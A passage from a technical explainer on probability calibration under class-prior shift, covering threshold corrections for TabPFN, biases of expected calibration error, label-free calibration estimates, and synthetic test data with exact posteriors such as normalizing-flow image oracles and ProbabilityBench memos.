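However, the test sets were always balanced, so even exact posteriors for the context population would have looked too low. The result is therefore mostly the expected effect of label shift and does not show that the network misjudges the population its context came from. In the earlier medical comparison, TabPFN's probabilities were close to calibrated on data that kept the original imbalance.

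McDowell and colleagues lower the decision threshold from 0.5 to the minority class's share of the context, which gives the same decisions as correcting the probabilities for balanced classes. They compared this threshold with several ways of balancing the context:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Threshold at the minority share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
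| Undersampling | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Oversampling | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic examples | 69.1% | 40.7% |

Undersampling did nearly as well as moving the threshold and also reduces the computation needed for prediction, because TabPFN's computation grows with the square of the number of context rows. Oversampling did worse than no correction. McDowell and colleagues think that the network fits the repeated rows too closely, so it assigns high probabilities to the minority class only for inputs near the copies. This would also help explain why oversampling left TabPFN's probabilities too low in the medical comparison, even though duplicating positives should have raised them.

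Moving the threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. In one test with only 25 context rows, the AUC was much lower when 10% of the rows were in the minority class than when the classes were balanced. Pretraining therefore does not remove the problem of having few minority examples. McDowell and colleagues measured accuracy after moving the threshold but not the calibration of corrected probabilities, and they left tasks with more than two classes to future work.

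## Checking calibration with labels from deployment, or without them

After correcting its network, a hospital can check the new probabilities by labelling some of its own patients. Each patient is either sick or healthy, so a single label cannot confirm or refute a probability of 3.9%, and the hospital can only compare the probabilities for a group of patients with how often the disease occurs in that group. The result depends on how the hospital forms the groups, which classes it checks and how many labels it has.

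### Why calibrated models look miscalibrated

ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins. In a finite sample, chance produces a gap in almost every bin, and absolute gaps cannot cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has 15 equally full bins, each with a true accuracy of 90%. Its ECE averages about 0.07 with 200 labelled cases, 0.02 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 20,000. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a million samples of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of a real image network. The 15-bin ECE was consistently large.

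Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are 0.82 and should be 0.77, while the other half are 0.88 and should be 0.93. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its gap is zero. For two-class problems with bins of equal width, Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove that the average error of ECE with B bins and n labels is at most

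(1 + L)/B + √(2B log 2 / n)

where L limits how steeply the true frequency can change with the predicted probability. The first term covers errors hidden inside bins, and the second covers chance. The bound is lowest when B grows with the cube root of n, so eight times as many labels justify twice as many bins and halve the bound. It is too loose to indicate the actual error, since with L = 1 and 1,000 labels its lowest value is 0.27.

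Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They recommend two alternatives to the standard ECE. The debiased version subtracts an estimate of how much of each bin's squared gap is due to chance. The sweep estimator uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. The debiased version was better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep estimator for miscalibrated ones. They also used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods for ten networks. Using the standard ECE led to the best method for three networks, and using the sweep estimator led to it for seven.

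The details of the subtraction matter when bins are small. An earlier method divided each bin's estimated variance by the number of cases in the bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) divides by one less than that number and proves that this leaves less bias.

Sampling noise also inflates measured ECE less for more accurate models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives this for a squared version of ECE when accuracy is above 50%. With 100 cases in a bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap between confidence and measured accuracy of 0.037 if its true accuracy in the bin is 70%, and 0.017 if it is 95%. A prior correction that raises accuracy can therefore lower measured ECE a little without improving calibration.

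A simulation shows how much of an observed ECE could be due to chance. The hospital draws an artificial label for each patient from the network's probabilities, calculates ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The network is perfectly calibrated for these artificial labels, so any ECE in the simulation comes from chance. If the ECE with the real labels falls well within the simulated range, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

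### An estimate that tends to be too low

Another approach is to fit a recalibrator on some of the labelled cases and measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. With log loss, the ideal recalibrator would reduce the expected loss by the calibration loss defined in the first section. No fitted recalibrator can do better, so on average the measured reduction is no larger than the calibration loss.

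*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to other measures, including the absolute gaps that ECE is meant to estimate. With two classes, the recalibrator only has to show whether each held-out probability is too high or too low. The estimated calibration error is the average of the probability minus the label where the probability is too high, and the label minus the probability where it is too low. When the uncorrected two-score model is used where 10% of cases are positive, both scores are too high, so the estimate is the mean probability minus the fraction of positives, 0.356 − 0.1 = 0.256, the same error as before.

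To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed models with a known calibration error. They took the outputs of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass models, fitted another model to predict the real labels from these outputs, and drew new labels from its probabilities. For the new labels, these probabilities are the true class frequencies for each output.

With two classes, most estimators that reuse the same labels for fitting and evaluation overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the held-out versions did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE was the most accurate estimator for multiclass models, but with two classes an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins estimated absolute error about as well. V-ECE was typically 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and 72% with more, but its squared form was only 37% and 30% of the true squared error. Because V-ECE tends to be too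 low, a clearly positive value is good evidence of miscalibration, but a low value is weak evidence of good calibration, especially in the squared form.

### Errors that cancel between classes

More labels do not help if the measure itself overlooks the error. The uncorrected two-score model has a top-class ECE of zero at 10% positives, although both its probabilities are wrong. Splitting the cases by predicted class shows why:

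| Predicted class | Share of cases | Confidence | Accuracy | Share × (confidence − accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.308 | +0.128 |
| Negative | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.973 | −0.128 |

Both groups have a confidence of 0.8, so they share a bin and the errors cancel. A change in class frequencies tends to produce such errors, because the network becomes overconfident about classes that are now rarer and underconfident about those that are now more common.

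Checking each class's probability separately reveals the error, but averaging the results over many classes can hide it. If one class out of 100 has an error of 0.05 and the others have none, the average is only 0.0005, so it is better to report a separate result for each class that matters. The simplest check for each class is to compare the sum of its predicted probabilities with the number of cases that actually belong to it, because a wrong prior usually makes the two differ.

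### Counting labels for a rare class

The precision of this check depends on the number of labelled cases in the class rather than the total number of labels. If 1% of patients are sick, 1,000 randomly chosen patients include about 10 sick ones, with a standard error of 3.1. If the hospital mistakenly corrected the X-ray network for a prevalence of 1.5%, the network would predict about 15 sick patients among the 1,000. Even if 15 were the correct expectation, chance would produce 10 or fewer about one time in eight, so a count of 10 is not enough to show the mistake. With 10,000 labels, the network would predict 148 sick patients and the hospital would find about 100, which leaves little doubt that the predictions are too high.

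The relative standard error of a rare class's share is about 1/√k, where k is the number of labelled cases in that class. It is 32% with 10 cases and 10% with 100. Getting 100 cases of a class takes 200 labels when two classes are balanced, but 10,000 when the class has 1% prevalence.

The hospital can use its labels more efficiently by choosing patients according to the network's output. If it labels 1,000 random patients, 206 have the X-ray finding and about 8 of those are sick. If it instead labels 500 patients with the finding and 500 without, it can expect 19 sick patients with the finding. Choosing at random within each group keeps the group's frequency of disease correct, and the hospital can then weight the two groups by their real shares of the patient population. Adding known sick patients from its records would not work because it would raise the frequency of disease within each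 group.

### Why ECE needs log loss or the Brier score beside it

Calibration measures cannot distinguish a corrected network from a model that ignores the image. The next table compares three models at 1% prevalence, assuming unlimited labels:

| Model | Top-class ECE | Error for "sick" | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray network, uncorrected | 0 | 0.314 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
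| X-ray network, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.0097 |
| 1% for every patient | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.0099 |

Top-class ECE is the same for the uncorrected network, the corrected network, and a constant prediction that gives everyone a 1% probability of being sick. Checking the calibration of the "sick" probability on its own shows that the uncorrected network is miscalibrated, but only log loss and the Brier score show that the corrected network is better than the constant prediction.

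A controlled study of training losses shows how misleading ECE can be in practice. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, trained small networks on artificial data in ten classes, with 30 times as many examples in the largest class as in the smallest. The test data were balanced. The table gives averages over five runs, with a uniform prediction added for comparison:

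| Training loss | Balanced accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.164 | 2.295 | 0.898 | 0.042 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.629 | 1.128 | 0.517 | 0.051 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 0.628 | 1.158 | 0.514 | 0.058 |
| 10% for every class | 0.100 | 2.303 | 0.900 | 0 |

Of the three networks, the one trained with cross-entropy had the lowest ECE, but its log loss was only 0.008 nats better than a uniform prediction's. As Sarkar points out, its ECE was small because its predictions were nearly uniform. This result is probably due more to when training stopped than to cross-entropy. Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest log loss on balanced validation data. A network that learns an imbalanced prior does badly on such data, so this rule would favour a version that had learned very little. The comparison did not include cross-entropy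 followed by a prior correction.

Any report of ECE should therefore include log loss or the Brier score on the same cases. Log loss is more sensitive to errors on rare classes. Predicting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 adds 0.014 nats to the expected log loss, 87 times as much as predicting 0.509 when it is 0.5, while both errors raise the expected Brier score by the same amount. However, log loss becomes infinite if the correct class ever gets a probability of zero, as happened with Jev in the previous section.

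*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ranked calibration methods by how much they improved the Brier score across nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. Recalibration cannot reduce grouping loss, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. The score also gets worse if the calibrator discards information.

By this measure, smooth calibrators did better than those that replace each probability with the average for its bin. The binning methods ranked well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. With two classes, Platt scaling on the log-odds, which fits one scale and one constant, was among the three best methods. BCTS is the same method in that case, so this result supports using it for two-class problems. With more classes, the best method was structured matrix scaling, which multiplies the log probabilities by a matrix and limits its entries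 with a penalty. On images it beat about 95% of the other methods on average, while the uncalibrated outputs beat fewer than 20%. Matrix scaling without that penalty was hardly better than fitting a single temperature. CalArena does not study changes in class frequencies, so these rankings apply most directly to the calibration step before a prior correction.

### Estimating the error from source labels

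If the hospital has no labels of its own, it can reuse the source labels under the label shift assumption. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, do this by reweighting the source labels with the prior ratio w(k), which comes from a method such as RLLS or EM. For class k and a bin b of its predicted probability, the estimated frequency in the target population is

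w(k) × (share of source examples that are in class k and bin b) / (share of target inputs in bin b)

In the two-score example, 40% of source cases are positive with a high score and 10% are positive with a low score. The weight for positives is 0.2, and 26% of target inputs get the high score. The estimated frequency of positives among those inputs is 0.2 × 0.4/0.26 = 0.308, the same value that unlimited target labels would give. For the low score, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.1/0.74 = 0.027. Comparing these frequencies with the outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a calibration error of 0.256 for the positive class.

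Popordanoska and colleagues tested the method on product reviews and on photographs from wildlife cameras, resampling the target data so that all classes were equally common. The table gives their class-by-class calibration error, multiplied by 100, for some of the networks:

| Network and data | Source, with labels | Target, with labels | Target, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
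| RoBERTa, reviews | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| ResNet-50, wildlife | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| ViT-Large, wildlife | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

For the reviews, the estimates were much closer to the target error than the source error was, but the estimate for ViT-Large was 28% too high. In further tests on tumour images, estimates were least accurate with 1,000 cases, the smallest number tried, and with 50 bins instead of 10 to 20. They also got worse as the source data became more imbalanced, with as few as 160 positives against 16,000 negatives. On photographs in 100 classes with long-tailed frequencies, weights from RLLS gave better estimates than those from EM with BCTS, although EM was usually more accurate in the earlier comparison, where the source classes were balanced.

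The same weights can also be used to estimate the target log loss, by multiplying each source example's loss by the weight of its class and averaging the results. For the corrected X-ray network and a balanced source population, this gives 0.048 nats, the figure in the table above. This estimate is useful when there are no target labels, because ECE should not be used alone.

### Fitting a calibrator without target labels

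In *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024), the same group used the label-free estimate to fit a calibrator. The method tries different temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest estimated class-by-class error in the target population. The next table gives the actual error after calibration, summed over classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four networks:

| Data | Uncalibrated | Temperature from source labels | EM with BCTS | LaSCal |
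|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

The large advantage on 100 classes should be interpreted with caution because the target classes were balanced in all four rows. A very high temperature, which makes the predictions nearly uniform, would therefore also bring the class-by-class error close to zero. Popordanoska and colleagues note that LaSCal's temperatures were considerably higher than those of related methods on these photographs, and suggest that the optimisation process is responsible. Log loss could help show whether nearly uniform predictions explain the advantage, but accuracy could not, because temperature does not change the predicted class.

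The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. For one of the review networks, EM with BCTS had a lower class-by-class error than LaSCal (2.1 against 2.7) but a higher top-class ECE (3.5% against 2.8%). LaSCal needs a lot of data, about 4,000 cases in the tumour experiments. A temperature alone cannot correct for a new prior, so fitting BCTS with the weighted log loss that Godau and colleagues used is probably the better choice for most users.

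Podkopaev and Ramdas take a more cautious approach that comes with a guarantee. They sort labelled source examples into bins by the model's output, measure the class frequencies in each bin, and apply the prior correction to these frequencies. The corrected frequencies then replace the model's outputs.

In their example with two normal distributions, the classes are equally common in the source data but make up 20% and 80% of the target data, so the weights are 0.4 and 1.6. A bin with equal numbers of both classes in the source data gets a corrected probability of 0.8 for the class that is more common in the target data. In their simulation, the corrected probabilities closely matched the target frequencies with either true or estimated weights, while those from binning without the correction did not.

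The guarantee assumes label shift but nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the model. Adding up the absolute errors over all classes in a bin, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that

target error ≤ 2κ × source error + 2 × (largest error in any weight) / (smallest nonzero weight)

where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. Here κ is 1.6/0.4 = 4. With ten bins of 1,000 source examples each, their bound for the source error puts every probability within 0.055 of the true frequency, with 90% confidence. Multiplying by 2κ = 8 widens this to 0.44, even if the weights are exactly right. For a shift from 50% to 1%, κ is 99 and the guarantee is useless at any realistic sample size.

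Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound. If the source frequency in a bin is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.05 too high, the corrected probability is 0.83 instead of 0.80. The method still gives every input in a bin the same probability, which is the weakness CalArena found in binning. It also becomes impractical with many classes, because the number of bins needed to cover all combinations of probabilities grows too fast.

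### What reweighted source labels cannot check

If a hospital uses the same weights to correct its network and to check it, it can miss an error in the weights. In the two-score example, if the hospital assumes that 20% of cases are positive when only 10% are, the corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.059 instead of 0.308 and 0.027. If it then checks them using the reweighted binning of Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same weights, it gets 0.50 and 0.059 again and finds no error.

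Popordanoska and colleagues' estimate does respond to the mistake, because it divides by the observed share of target inputs in each bin. But for the high score it gives a frequency of 0.4 × 0.4/0.26 = 0.62, which suggests that the probability of 0.50 is too low, when it is too high. It also gives a total calibration error of 0.03, when the true value is 0.07.

The label shift assumption often fails. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight image tasks with real differences between training and test data. Prevalence changed in four of them, always together with something else, such as the scanner, the patient population or the location of the cameras. Reweighted source labels cannot account for these other changes. Methods that improved calibration on the shifted data often made it worse on data like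 the training set, so a hospital with both kinds of data should check calibration on each separately.

A modest number of labels from deployment can reveal errors that weighting does not detect. In the example with the wrong prior, the corrected network predicts 35 positives among 200 random target cases. The expected number of actual positives is 20, with a standard error of 4.2, so labelling those cases would very probably reveal the mistake.

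## How to build test data whose true class probabilities are known

All the checks in the previous section compare groups of predictions with groups of labels, so they can't show whether the predicted probability for an individual patient is right. Checking that requires the exact posterior, which is available only when someone has specified the whole process that generates the inputs and labels. The simplest such processes can be written in a few lines of algebra, and the most elaborate produce images or written case reports.

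### Why one label per input is not enough

Suppose a data set contains 10,000 different X-rays, of which 30% have the label "sick". Two processes could have produced these labels. In the first, every image leaves the diagnosis equally uncertain, and each patient has a 0.3 probability of disease. In the second, every image fully determines the diagnosis, but through a pattern too intricate for anyone to find. Since no image occurs twice, the labels look like independent draws either way. A model that assigns every patient a probability of 0.3 is calibrated in both cases, but its posterior error is zero in the first and 0.61 nats in the second. Collecting more images would not reveal which case applies.

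In practice, people assume that similar images have similar probabilities. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) makes no such assumption and proves a limit on how short a confidence interval for a label probability can be if it must be valid for every data distribution.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, call known class probabilities an essential requirement for synthetic data in calibration research.

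### Asking many people

One remedy is to collect more labels for each input. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which contains 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 47 to 63 per image. The paper uses the share of people who chose each class as an estimate of p(y|x). *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which contains 100 labels for each of 4,645 short texts. For most of these texts, annotators judged whether a statement follows from a context, contradicts it or does neither.

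These shares have sampling error. If half of all people would choose a class, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 51 judgments and 5 points with 100. If 2% would choose the class, 51 judgments include no vote for it about 36% of the time, and the estimated probability is then zero.

More annotators would reduce these errors, but the shares would still describe how people label an input, which may differ from how often such inputs belong to each class. In one ChaosNLI example, the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said the statement follows from the context, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it neither follows from the context nor contradicts it. The majority label changed for 25% of the ChaosNLI examples from one source and 32% of those from another. These rates are much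 higher than for typical texts because Nie and colleagues chose examples on which only three of the five original annotators agreed.

The label shares also depend on how annotators are asked. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a new round of labelling for 122 examples, in which annotators could choose several labels and had to explain their choices. Twelve examples with unanimous original labels were meant to catch careless annotators, but people disagreed about these too and gave legitimate reasons.

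Repeated labels are a poor basis for testing prior correction. One can resample the CIFAR-10H images so that only 1% are cats, but each annotator saw a balanced set, with 20 images from every class. Applying Bayes' rule to the share of annotators who chose each class gives the right posterior for the new population only if those shares were the right posterior for the old one, which nobody can check. ChaosNLI is better suited to testing whether a model reproduces human disagreement, and *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses it this way.

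### Closed-form distributions

To know the posterior exactly, one has to choose the class prior and p(x|y) first and generate the data from them. For each test case, one draws a class from the prior and an input from p(x|y) for that class, then calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule. To simulate label shift, one changes only the prior, both when drawing the classes and in Bayes' rule.

The simplest example has two normal distributions with means of +μ and −μ and the same variance σ². *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) derives its posterior. With equal priors, the log-odds are (2μ/σ²)x, which gives the 2x of earlier sections when μ and σ are both 1. With several measurements and a shared covariance matrix Σ, the log-odds are

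(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) + log(π₁/π₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and π₁ and π₂ the class priors. A change in the prior affects only the last term.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. With equal priors it is 1 − Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the means in standard deviations. For d = 2 this gives the 15.9% found earlier.

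Manokhin and Grønhaug list several older test problems of this kind, including four that Leo Breiman published in 1998. In one, ringnorm, the two classes have different variances, so the best boundary is curved. In another, threenorm, one class is a mixture of normal distributions. The posterior is still easy to calculate in both because it requires only each class's density at the given input.

These distributions are good for finding mistakes in a correction formula or in the code that applies it. They are a much easier test for a network than photographs, because the network doesn't have to learn features from pixels. Networks trained on few minority examples often fail to learn those features well, as earlier sections showed.

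### Flows with a shared map

Normalizing flows extend the calculation to images. A flow is an invertible network f that converts an image x into a vector z of the same size. Training makes the vectors from real images follow a simple distribution, usually a normal one. Running the network backwards then turns random vectors into new images. The density of an image is

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

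where p₀ is the density of the simple distribution and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant accounts for stretching. For example, if f halves a single number, the generated values are spread over twice the width, so the density at each value is half the density at the corresponding z.

In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained one flow for all classes, with a separate normal distribution of z for each class but the same covariance. The determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. An image therefore has the same posterior as its vector z has under the normal distributions, and the formula above applies. They also prove that the Bayes error is the same for images and vectors.

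Multiplying the standard deviations of z by a temperature τ above 1 makes the images harder to classify. For two equally common classes with d = 2, the Bayes error is 2.3% at τ = 0.5, 15.9% at τ = 1 and 30.9% at τ = 2. Unlike temperature scaling of a classifier's outputs, this changes both the images and the true posterior.

Theisen and colleagues describe their result as the "exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution". On CIFAR-10, the flow's Bayes error was 2.5%, although the best classifier at the time misclassified only 0.3% of the real test photographs. The 2.5% figure was therefore correct for the flow's images but much too high for the photographs. Theisen and colleagues used images of at most 32 × 32 pixels because their calculation of the Bayes error needed too much memory for larger ones.

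### The image oracle

*Beyond the Loss Curve* uses a stronger flow to produce larger images with known posteriors and calls the result an oracle. One version imitates AFHQ, about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, at 256 × 256 pixels. Another imitates ImageNet-64, which has 1,000 classes at 64 × 64 pixels.

The flow is TarFlow, from *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It divides an image into patches and shifts and rescales them in order, by amounts that a transformer calculates from the earlier patches. The determinant is then the product of the scaling factors. Several such passes in alternating directions make the whole map flexible enough for images.

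In the oracle, the map depends on the class, so the determinants no longer cancel. Calculating one posterior requires one density per class, or 1,000 densities for each ImageNet image. The class prior can still be chosen freely and is uniform by default. The paper also uses training sets with class shares as uneven as 70%, 20% and 10%, while keeping the flows fixed.

The paper reports these checks:

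| Measure | AFHQ | ImageNet-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 0.23% | 4.03% |
| Average entropy of the posterior (nats) | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| FID | 28.4 | 13.5 |
| Generated images with a near neighbour in the training data | 36% | 6.5% |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that a pretrained network computes from real and generated images, and lower is better. For comparison, Zhai and colleagues list a diffusion model with an FID of 1.55 on ImageNet at the same resolution. The oracle's images are also smoother than photographs. On AFHQ, their fine texture has only 56% to 69% of the variance found in real images, so classifying them by fur texture would be a different task from classifying real photographs that way.

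A near neighbour is a training image within a distance of 10 in a network's feature space. According to the paper, such pairs share pose and lighting but show different animals. But the median distance on AFHQ is only 11.0, so many other generated images lie just outside the limit. Near-copies would make the test less varied, but they would not make the posteriors wrong, because the flow's density accounts for them.

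The paper also reports that generated images cover about 90% of the real ones in both data sets. This figure is a poor measure of quality, because a real image counts as covered if its distance to the generated images is below the 90th percentile of such distances. Almost any generator would therefore score about 90%.

The classes in the AFHQ version hardly overlap, which is its main weakness for testing prior correction. The best possible classifier would get only 23 of 10,000 images wrong. As an earlier section showed, skipping the correction does little harm on average when classes overlap this little. ImageNet-64 has more overlap, and the best possible classifier would get about 400 of 10,000 images wrong.

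### When the oracle's posteriors are exact

Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior only if the images follow the density used in the calculation. TarFlow's best-looking images do not follow it, because Zhai and colleagues train on images with added noise, remove the noise from generated images, and use guidance, which pushes each image towards features typical of its class. In one comparison on ImageNet, guidance improved FID from 25.3 to 5.7.

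Guidance can change the true posterior. For example, if two equally frequent classes have normal distributions with variance 1 and means +1 and −1, the log-odds are 2x. If guidance moves the means of the generated values to +1.5 and −1.5, the true log-odds become 3x. At x = 1, the correct probability is then 0.95, but the original densities give 0.88.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* also reports results with guidance, but its posteriors are exact only for images generated without guidance or noise removal. Better flows may still have this limitation, since *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) substantially improves TarFlow's images by repeatedly removing noise after generating them.

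The labels must also follow the posterior, so each label must be either the class that generated the image or a random draw from the posterior. In its comparison of label types, *Beyond the Loss Curve* instead gives each image the label of its most likely class. An image with a posterior of 0.7 for "cat" then always gets the label "cat", so the right output for a network trained on these labels is 1 instead of 0.7.

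The AFHQ posteriors have a further problem, disclosed only in the paper's appendix. They use a "smoothing temperature" of 500, while the ImageNet posteriors use 1. A smoothing temperature normally divides the log densities before the softmax. An AFHQ image consists of 196,608 numbers, so if one class's log density is higher by an average of 0.01 nats per number, the total is 1,966 nats higher. Without smoothing, the posterior for that class is practically 1. Dividing by 500 reduces the difference to 3.9 nats and the probability to 0.98.

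The smoothed probability is calculated exactly, but it is not the posterior of the process that generated the images. Among images with a smoothed probability of 0.98, practically all would come from the more likely class, so a network that correctly learned this pattern would appear overconfident compared with the smoothed values. Even the AFHQ Bayes error of 0.23% may result from the smoothing if it was calculated from smoothed probabilities.

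Drawing a new label for each image from the smoothed probabilities makes those probabilities exact, but it creates a new task in which the flow's densities no longer describe the classes. To simulate label shift, one would then have to select images by their new labels and use the average smoothed probability of each class as the source prior. Changing the prior inside the smoothed formula could produce large errors. If the temperature also divides the log of the prior, changing the prior from 50% to 1% shifts the log-odds by 0.009 instead of 4.60.

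### Text worlds with hidden factors

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) test language models by generating short memos about simulated events and asking the models for the probability of an outcome. The three simulated worlds cover whether a paper is accepted, whether a company defaults on its debts, and whether an AI worker leaks a secret.

We draw each case's factors from known distributions. A fixed rule determines the outcome from all the factors, but the memo states only some of them. An outcome's posterior probability given the memo is the total probability of the factor combinations that fit the memo and lead to that outcome, divided by the total probability of all combinations that fit the memo.

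In the peer-review world, each paper has eight qualities, each with a level of 0, 1 or 2. The paper's score is a weighted sum of these levels, plus bonuses for certain combinations. The paper is accepted if the score plus a random adjustment is at least 11.5 and the paper has no serious technical flaw. The adjustment is a whole number that is zero with probability 0.72, positive with probability 0.14 and negative with probability 0.14.

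One published memo describes a theoretical paper with a sound argument and strong evidence but little novelty. The paper's score is 12.0, so it is accepted unless the adjustment is negative, and its posterior probability of acceptance is 0.86. If the memo did not mention novelty, the posterior would be 0.93, the average of the acceptance probabilities for the three novelty levels (0.86, 0.98 and 0.995), weighted by the probabilities of those levels (0.48, 0.27 and 0.25).

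Hiding more factors makes the outcome harder to predict, and Dai and colleagues calculate the Bayes error at three levels:

| World | Least hidden | Medium | Most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Secret leak | 1.9% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| Credit default | 2.6% | 10.8% | 16.7% |

Classes overlap much more here than in the AFHQ images, which makes these worlds more useful for testing prior correction.

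The secret-leak world has too many possible memos to list, but its posterior has a simple formula. The secret is one of 26 letters. Half the workers write it into a 16-letter file identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report, and all the other letters are random. Suppose the memo says that the secret is one of m letters, and the letter at the relevant position is among them. A leak produces that letter with probability 1/m and chance produces it with probability 1/26, so the posterior is

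(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

For m = 8 this is 0.765. If the letter is not among the m possibilities, the probability of a leak is zero.

Changing the class prior is easy in this world, because whether a worker leaks is independent of everything else. If only 1% of workers leaked, the posterior of 0.765 would become 0.032. In the other two worlds, the rule determines the prior. For example, 24.1% of papers are accepted. Raising the required score would lower this share, but it would also change which papers are accepted, and therefore p(x|y). To change only the prior, one can generate many papers and select accepted and rejected ones at random in the desired proportions. The prior correction then gives the new posterior exactly, because both priors are known. If accepted papers made up 5% of the selection, the memo with a posterior of 0.86 would drop to 0.50.

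All this assumes that the wording preserves the probabilities. Dai and colleagues prove that it does under two conditions. The text must depend only on the visible factors and on things unrelated to the case, and a reader must be able to recover every visible factor from it. If a language model knew which papers had been rejected when it wrote the memos, it might describe those papers less warmly, and the tone would be evidence that the calculated posterior doesn't include. If the model left out a visible factor, the calculated posterior would be based on information that the reader doesn't have.

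ProbabilityBench meets both conditions by using a fixed phrase for each value, and a program can read the factors back from the text. This makes the memos more repetitive than real documents, but each memo also includes eight irrelevant details, such as the page count or the month of submission, that a model has to learn to ignore.

The rules are also invented. A model that knows how real conferences choose papers could give a sensible probability that differs from the exact one, because a single memo does not show the weights or the required score. The main comparison of 16 models therefore gives each model 25 example memos with their outcomes before asking about a new one.

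## Scoring a network against exact posteriors under a changed prior

When the exact posterior is known for every test input, a network's posterior error is the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's output, averaged over the test set. Calculating this error requires no labels, and comparing it before and after a prior correction shows how much of it the correction removes.

### How log loss splits

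Let q be the exact posterior of an input, s the network's output and c the class frequencies among all inputs with the same output. Combining the two splits from the first section gives

log loss = average H(q) + average KL(q‖c) + average KL(c‖s)

H(q) is the entropy of the posterior, and its average is the lowest log loss any model can reach with these inputs. The other two terms, the grouping loss and the calibration loss, add up to the posterior error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a split of this kind for any proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. For log loss, the grouping loss equals the information about the class that the input contains but the output does not.

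The irreducible entropy depends on what information the input contains. In the peer-review world of ProbabilityBench, it averages 0.114 nats when the memos describe all eight qualities of a paper and 0.194 nats when they leave out its novelty. No model can eliminate this difference using only the shorter memos, but a person could do so by asking about the paper's novelty.

The entropy also changes with the class prior, which makes log loss hard to compare between populations. For example, the overconfident two-score network outputs 0.941 and 0.059 where the source posteriors are 0.8 and 0.2. Its log loss is 0.615 nats both in the balanced source population and in a target population with 10% positives. But the entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.252 nats, so the posterior error rises from 0.115 to 0.363. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* similarly cautions that, in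 its own results, a lower log loss after a shift may reflect the new mixture of classes and does not by itself show better calibration.

### Accuracy and calibration without label noise

Exact posteriors also give a better measure of accuracy. Expected accuracy is the average exact probability of the class the model predicts. It cannot exceed one minus the Bayes error, whereas ordinary accuracy can, because a model may match the sampled labels by luck or through access to them.

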